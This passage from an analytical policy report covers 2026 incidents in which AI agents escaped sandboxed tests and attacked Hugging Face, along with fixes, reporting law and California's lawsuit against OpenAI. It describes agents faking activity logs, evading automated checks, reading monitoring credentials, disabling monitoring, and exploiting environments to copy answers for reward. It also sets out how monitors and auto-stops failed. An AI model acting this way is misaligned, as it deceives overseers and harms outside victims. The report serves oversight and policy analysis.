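OpenAI was also building tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload. In July, responders had taken more than five hours to work out which test to stop. Another tool would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond soon enough.

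Much of this depends on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these can miss serious incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own past incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 breach, which had worried the company most, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's monitors also examine a model's actions, which should help, but Anthropic's result is a good reason to keep a separate alarm on the network.

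### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic's main fix is a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs and ends the task without waiting for a human decision, then alerts a person. The company says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the three breaches it disclosed in July, although it tested them on cases it already knew about.

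The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it put these measures in place, and paused its internal tests more briefly. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It used a modified version of the classifier in those environments because a model in training might otherwise learn to evade the monitor. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review.

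Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These address the mistakes in Irregular's environment quite directly:

- the environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation;
- under close supervision, the model first tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds;
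- testers confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't;
- the prompt tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet;
- a monitor ends any run that goes outside the permitted scope and alerts a person.

The published practices set no deadline for telling Anthropic about an incident. They should make breaches rarer and stop them sooner, but the tester could still wait a week before reporting one. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about when staff must escalate an incident to leadership or report it to victims and the government. OpenAI has published much more on that subject.

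The post also describes a large transfer of staff that began in April, months before anyone discovered the breaches. As its models and its use of agents grew, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

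Few companies would stop most product development for security, so this was a serious commitment. But it concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, so the extra engineers could not find the breaches, which took place in a partner's environment that nobody had asked them to check.

Anthropic has also agreed to a broader outside inquiry than OpenAI did. METR has an initial eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can extend, and may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. With this access, METR could find out whether anyone noticed a warning before July, which was outside the mandate of the OpenAI inquiry.

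It is not established whether Google or Meta made comparable changes after their own incidents.

### The test on 20 September

The first publicly known test of OpenAI's new rules came less than five weeks after the company announced them. On Sunday 20 September, an agent in training was working on an information-search task in an environment that should have had no internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The agent used it to send at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

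*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. The table compares them with the rules from August.

| Step | OpenAI's rule or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | Within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces the activity | Alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query |
| Get a response | Page responders at any hour for the most severe alerts | A reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack 3 minutes later |
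| Pause the activity | Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Staff stopped the run about 2.5 hours after the alert |
| Stop automatically | Tools in development to end evaluations if nobody responds | OpenAI expected the run to stop by itself, but it didn't |

The detection repair worked. The alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, whereas in July agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led anyone to stop them. Because the alert was real, the 30-minute rule required staff to pause the run by about 42 minutes after that query, but it continued for roughly another two hours.

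California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. OpenAI's own figure is slightly longer. The two sides seem to agree on the basic facts but disagree about how much those facts reveal about the company's safeguards.

The rule does not allow staff to leave a run going because its behaviour looks harmless so far, even if, as OpenAI might argue, the agent did little harm and the reviewer could see that. An agent that can reach a chatbot through a gap in the network might use the same gap for something worse. The alert may also never have triggered the full paging procedure. In that case, the fault lay in how OpenAI had graded the alert, because breaking out of a sealed environment ought to count as a violation of a critical security boundary.

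The acknowledgement on Slack shows a weakness that any developer could have. An acknowledgement shows that someone has seen an alert, but not that anyone has decided what to do. If an automatic stop applies only when nobody responds, a person could cancel it by acknowledging the alert and then spend hours investigating. The countdown to the automatic stop should continue until a responder either stops the run or records why the alert is false.

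Once OpenAI understood the failure, it abandoned training of that model and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further for weaknesses. It published its report five days after the incident, far sooner than it had told Australia about Medicare. But the report may not cover everything that happened that weekend. Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

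Two days before the incident, Stan reports, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order calling for a "kill switch" that could shut down frontier models, with regular checks of the mechanism. A bill in Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to shut down. It isn't clear that either measure would have shortened the delay on 20 September, since OpenAI's staff could already stop the run and did so by hand. The regular checks might have helped more than the switch, because they could have revealed that the automatic stop didn't work.

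### Outside evaluators from November

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI also announced that four independent evaluators will monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (quoted in CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

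Outside evaluators could help, particularly if they can raise an alert without going through the team that runs the test. But they could miss the next incident of this kind if they watch only pre-release tests, because the message board first appeared in training runs in May and the September escape also happened during training.

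## Whether the 2026 incidents were reportable, and proposals to change the threshold

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion into Hugging Face. That conclusion is defensible under the wording of SB 53, but the argument against it grew stronger in late August, when OpenAI and METR published their findings.

### The intrusion under California's definition

Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported such harm here. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

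The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena analyzed it in July, when little more than the two companies' first statements was public. They thought the intrusion might meet some of the conditions but doubted that it met them all. The table adds the evidence that came out later.

| Condition | Known in July | Known by the end of August | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model acts | The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | About 700 agents joined the attack | Yes |
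| It uses deceptive techniques | The agents got around restrictions, but nobody outside knew whether they hid it | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Probably |
| It does so against its developer | The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They evaded automated checks at OpenAI as well as at Hugging Face | Probably |
| It does so to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents escaped a sealed test environment | They read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool | Probably |
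| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking skill | Some agents were in training, not in a test | Probably |
| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Losses were limited and nobody was hurt | Hundreds of agents had worked together, and training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour | Disputed |

It is harder now than it was in July to argue that the agents simply used every means available to finish their task. Mission Local, drawing on METR's report, describes agents that faked parts of their own logs, and a false log entry is deceptive on almost any definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans than into evading automated checks. OpenAI could still dispute the agents' purpose, because an agent that fakes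 a log to get a better score has deceived its developer but may not have been trying to subvert the developer's monitoring.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law's exclusion for evaluations as expressly covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading would exempt almost anything a model did during a test. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly and conclude that it does not cover a test of hacking skill. Their reading fits the statute's wording better.

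The sixth condition is OpenAI's best defence, because the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. But OpenAI had relied on an isolated environment and on monitoring to make these tests safe, and both failed. OpenAI also said in its technical report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. One agent exploited a flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received the reward. The models could therefore have been learning this behaviour, which makes it a worse sign than a single accident.

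A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the 2026 incidents were reportable. A cautious company would probably have filed a report, because California's form fits on one page and the company could have explained its doubts there.

### What the state said

At an Assembly privacy committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

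An agency spokesperson later explained the narrow threshold to Mission Local by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good reason to leave out an ordinary break-in to an AI company's email server, but it doesn't explain why the state would not want to hear about an attack by the company's own models.

Snow's statement does not settle the law, because the Attorney General, not Cal OES, sues companies that fail to report. But any developer accused of failing to report a similar incident would cite it in its defense.

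Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the Legislature passed it. Her doubt is understandable, but it isn't evidence that a company has broken the law. Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office appears to have published how many reports it has received, and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027. Even a count of zero could mean either that no incident qualified or that companies failed to report the ones that did.

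The breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed also fell outside SB 53, according to Mission Local. Anthropic's case for not reporting looks stronger than OpenAI's because Anthropic's models mostly wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It is hard for a model to deceive its developer by attacking what it believes is a practice target the developer gave it.

A later disclosure by OpenAI may fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face intrusion does. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. The target was clearly the developer's own monitoring, and the evaluation exclusion would not apply if the agents did this during ordinary work and hid it. Whether the episode was reportable would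 again depend on how much it increased catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES is not public.

### Whether the European duty applied

Whether the intrusion was reportable in Europe depends partly on which model did what. The Next Web reports that the duties in Article 55 apply once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model it had never released. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report what the research model did.

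GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model, is harder to exclude because OpenAI had released it. OpenAI might argue that the copy in the test, which had its cyber filters switched off, was not the product it sold. But the Code commits signatories to tracking serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. The Act also covers harm that a model "directly or indirectly" leads to. If agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol contributed materially to the intrusion, it shouldn't matter that the research model contributed more.

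The event must also count as a serious incident. According to The Next Web, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody died and no essential service failed, so the event doesn't fit well with the harms listed in the Act, although the theft of private data might raise a question under data protection law. It fits the Code's "serious cybersecurity breach" much better, because that term expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code's safety chapter. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, its first report was due on 25 July.

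OpenAI therefore probably owed the AI Office a report under the Code because of the released model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed one. It did file a report about a much less serious event, its agents' posts on a German wiki. This suggests that OpenAI does not regard its internal agents as wholly outside the European rules, though it may have filed that report voluntarily.

Under the market condition, a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release, and runs it only inside the company, may have fewer reporting duties for that model than for a safer one it sells.

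### What a process limited to reportable events would have done

If the officials are right, an incident process built only to catch events that OpenAI must report in California could have let the agents carry on. Staff could have checked every alert from May to July against the statute, correctly concluded that no report was due, and closed the file.

SB 53 would not have required anyone to warn Hugging Face either. As KQED notes, California requires companies to disclose data breaches they suffer, but no equivalent rule requires a developer to publicly disclose that its model has broken out. SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to contact the authorities about the incident, but a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about it.

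A developer with such a narrow process might also go years without filing a report, leaving its staff with no practice until somebody had been hurt. For these reasons, a finding that an event is not reportable should settle only the legal question. Someone still has to decide whether to warn the victim and whether the test may restart.

### Proposals to lower the threshold

#### OpenAI's request

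On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

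OpenAI defines those incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would cover failed attempts. But it would exclude agents that attack only their developer's own systems, because it requires an outside victim. OpenAI addresses those separately by asking for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. In the quoted request, OpenAI also asks for a duty to monitor but does not spell out a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

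Outsiders had mixed reactions to the request. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was glad to hear a developer say that a model can be dangerous before its release, an idea he thinks is still new to policymakers. But he found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny", since the company had backed the law only after Newsom signed it. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while they fight "commonsense guardrails". Whatever OpenAI's motives, the wording it requested would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

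The Legislature was in the last days of its session, and Politico reported that OpenAI might be too late to get the changes through.

#### A wider duty with a short first notice

Arnold and Llerena would go further and make reporting depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest that three kinds of information should qualify: anything unexpected, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft, loss of control or deception would each be enough to trigger a report, even if nobody was hurt. Events that involved neither loss of control nor deception could also be reportable.

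To keep reporting manageable, they would have a company send a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with containing an incident. A thorough report would follow once the company had resolved the incident, or when officials asked for it. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have more relaxed deadlines, and that only a small group of the most severe events need a rapid response from the police or others. They favour periodic reports for information about unreleased models.

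The full report would also contain much more than California's four items. Arnold and Llerena would ask how long the company took to detect and contain the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, how soon it warned those affected, and when it planned to restart testing. In OpenAI's case, truthful answers would have revealed the May observation, the June decision and the July restart.

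The next table compares the proposals based on the plain meaning of their wording. The first column of answers follows the California officials' narrow view where they have given one.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53 now? | Within OpenAI's definition? | Within Arnold and Llerena's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's access to non-public Australian government data | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
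| Posts on the German wiki | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Agent that escaped a training environment on 20 September | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal agents disabling monitoring | Depends on the risk | No | Yes |
| An outsider steals model weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |

On 3 August, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for a law requiring developers to disclose hacks by their agents and publish the agents' traces, showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Those traces would greatly help outside researchers, but they could also expose working attack methods and stolen passwords to attackers, so a company would have to edit them first.

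#### Sorting reports at the receiving end

A wider reporting duty would send more reports to the state, and somebody there would have to decide which ones matter. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how to triage incident information among the design choices California is making now. They expect those choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They defend SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims, but they also write that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic.

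Cal OES faces the same difficulty in triaging incidents as companies do. If it had received a one-page notice about agents using a package service as a message board, an official who had never seen such a thing could easily have filed it under software faults, much as OpenAI did. The agency would need staff who know how these models behave in tests, or access to people who do.

#### The law Newsom vetoed

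State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote the stricter SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He now believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had several reporting triggers. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still strong. He is running for Congress, and the incident helps his case that critics were wrong to call his warnings science fiction.

His claim is plausible but not certain. The final text of SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of certain events, including autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, even if it involved no deception. But the event would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about risk as they can make now.

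The bill's requirements for yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down might have mattered more than its reporting duty. Calvin argues that mandatory audits could have prompted work to prevent such incidents. An auditor examining how OpenAI isolated its tests might well have found the weak package service, although a yearly audit could also have ended before the agents' tests began.

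Newsom's office replies that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's required yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged the veto, told Mission Local they did not regret it, and Khanna said Congress should do the regulating.

### The case against wider duties

#### Volume and diverted staff

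Nobody knows how many reports a broad reporting duty would produce. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that developers were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. The allegation is unproven, and such counts depend heavily on what a company treats as an event.

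An invented example shows why the size of the first notice matters. Suppose a developer has 3,000 reportable events a year, and a short notice takes two hours to write and a full report another 40. If every event needs both documents, the developer spends 126,000 hours a year on them (3,000 × 42), which is the work of about 70 people at 1,800 hours each. If officials ask for a full report on only one event in 20, the total falls to 12,000 hours (3,000 × 2 + 150 × 40), or about seven people. A developer with 80 events a year would need about two people to write both documents for every event.

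Reporting also takes time from the people the company can least spare. On the first day of an incident, the engineer who understands the logs should be stopping the agents, not describing them to an official. A two-hour notice reduces this problem without removing it, because someone still has to interrupt that engineer to get the facts right. But a developer with the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic can afford to hire someone to write notices, so this objection supports shortening the forms more than it supports not reporting.

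#### Cost to smaller companies

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argues that OpenAI's proposal would raise costs for smaller developers and create a regulatory "moat" around established ones. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, when lobbying for fewer state rules. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

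This objection is serious against mandatory monitoring of every training run but weak against a reporting duty, which requires little of a company when nothing has happened. SB 53 also applies only to companies that have at least begun a training run above 10^26 operations, so it does not cover most start-ups. Kimura himself accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they favour OpenAI.

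#### State capacity

Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that the agencies that would receive the reports are weak. States often lack the money, expertise and political standing to handle national security matters. If a report stays in an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting with little benefit. They would therefore let states pass information to the federal government, and they criticise laws that restrict this, citing Illinois. They also suggest using Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

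That answer only works if a federal body is willing to act on what it receives. But an agency can learn to read reports more easily if it gets some, and Cal OES may have very few to learn from now.

#### Secrets and self-incrimination

A report about a breach may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed or a capability that competitors would like to copy. The public-records exemptions in the state laws help, but a wider reporting duty would still put many more such secrets in government files, which attackers could try to steal. A first notice can leave out most technical details, but officials would need them in a full report.

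Companies may worry more about their own government using the information they report against them than about someone stealing it. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office how often it had lost control of its agents, and the Attorney General has now included the number in a lawsuit against the company. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed. If every event a company discovers could become an allegation, the company has a reason to look less carefully, and a wider reporting duty would strengthen that reason.

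Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would work for routine events but not for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the state needs to know which company to call. For serious cases, it might be better for the state to adopt a version of the European Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state could still investigate the conduct described in the report.

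### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The caption of his complaint cites the statutes behind those claims but not SB 53. No court has ruled on either claim, and the details below that come from the complaint are allegations.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public by describing its tests as closely controlled. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. This conflicts with OpenAI's technical report, which describes an internal alert on 19 July and says OpenAI's own staff made the connection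 the next day.

Two arms of the same state assessed the attack under different legal tests. Cal OES found it too minor to report, while Bonta treats it as a threat to anything connected to the internet. A public nuisance claim requires an effect on a community or a considerable number of people, but it does not require showing a risk of 50 deaths. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

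The two laws also offer different remedies. Failure to report under SB 53 carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, those penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court might count violations quite differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more to the state than the penalties.

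#### How many incidents were there?

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. According to another IBTimes UK article, the complaint counts only 27 of these as publicly reported. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports the state's claim that the total is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI had been disclosing more incidents, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers one batch.

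Even if both numbers are right, the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI breached its reporting duty under SB 53, because loss of control without an injury is not a critical safety incident.

Bonta says he can't tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has thwarted his investigation. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as saying that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

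OpenAI rejects this account. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times, had not stonewalled, and had identified no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The company's objection that the suit singles it out is partly fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have had breaches of their own, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI's judgement of severity is also hard to test while the details of most of the incidents remain private.

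The suit may produce those details through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the court could order better monitoring and that discovery could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The public may never see that accounting if the two sides settle before trial.
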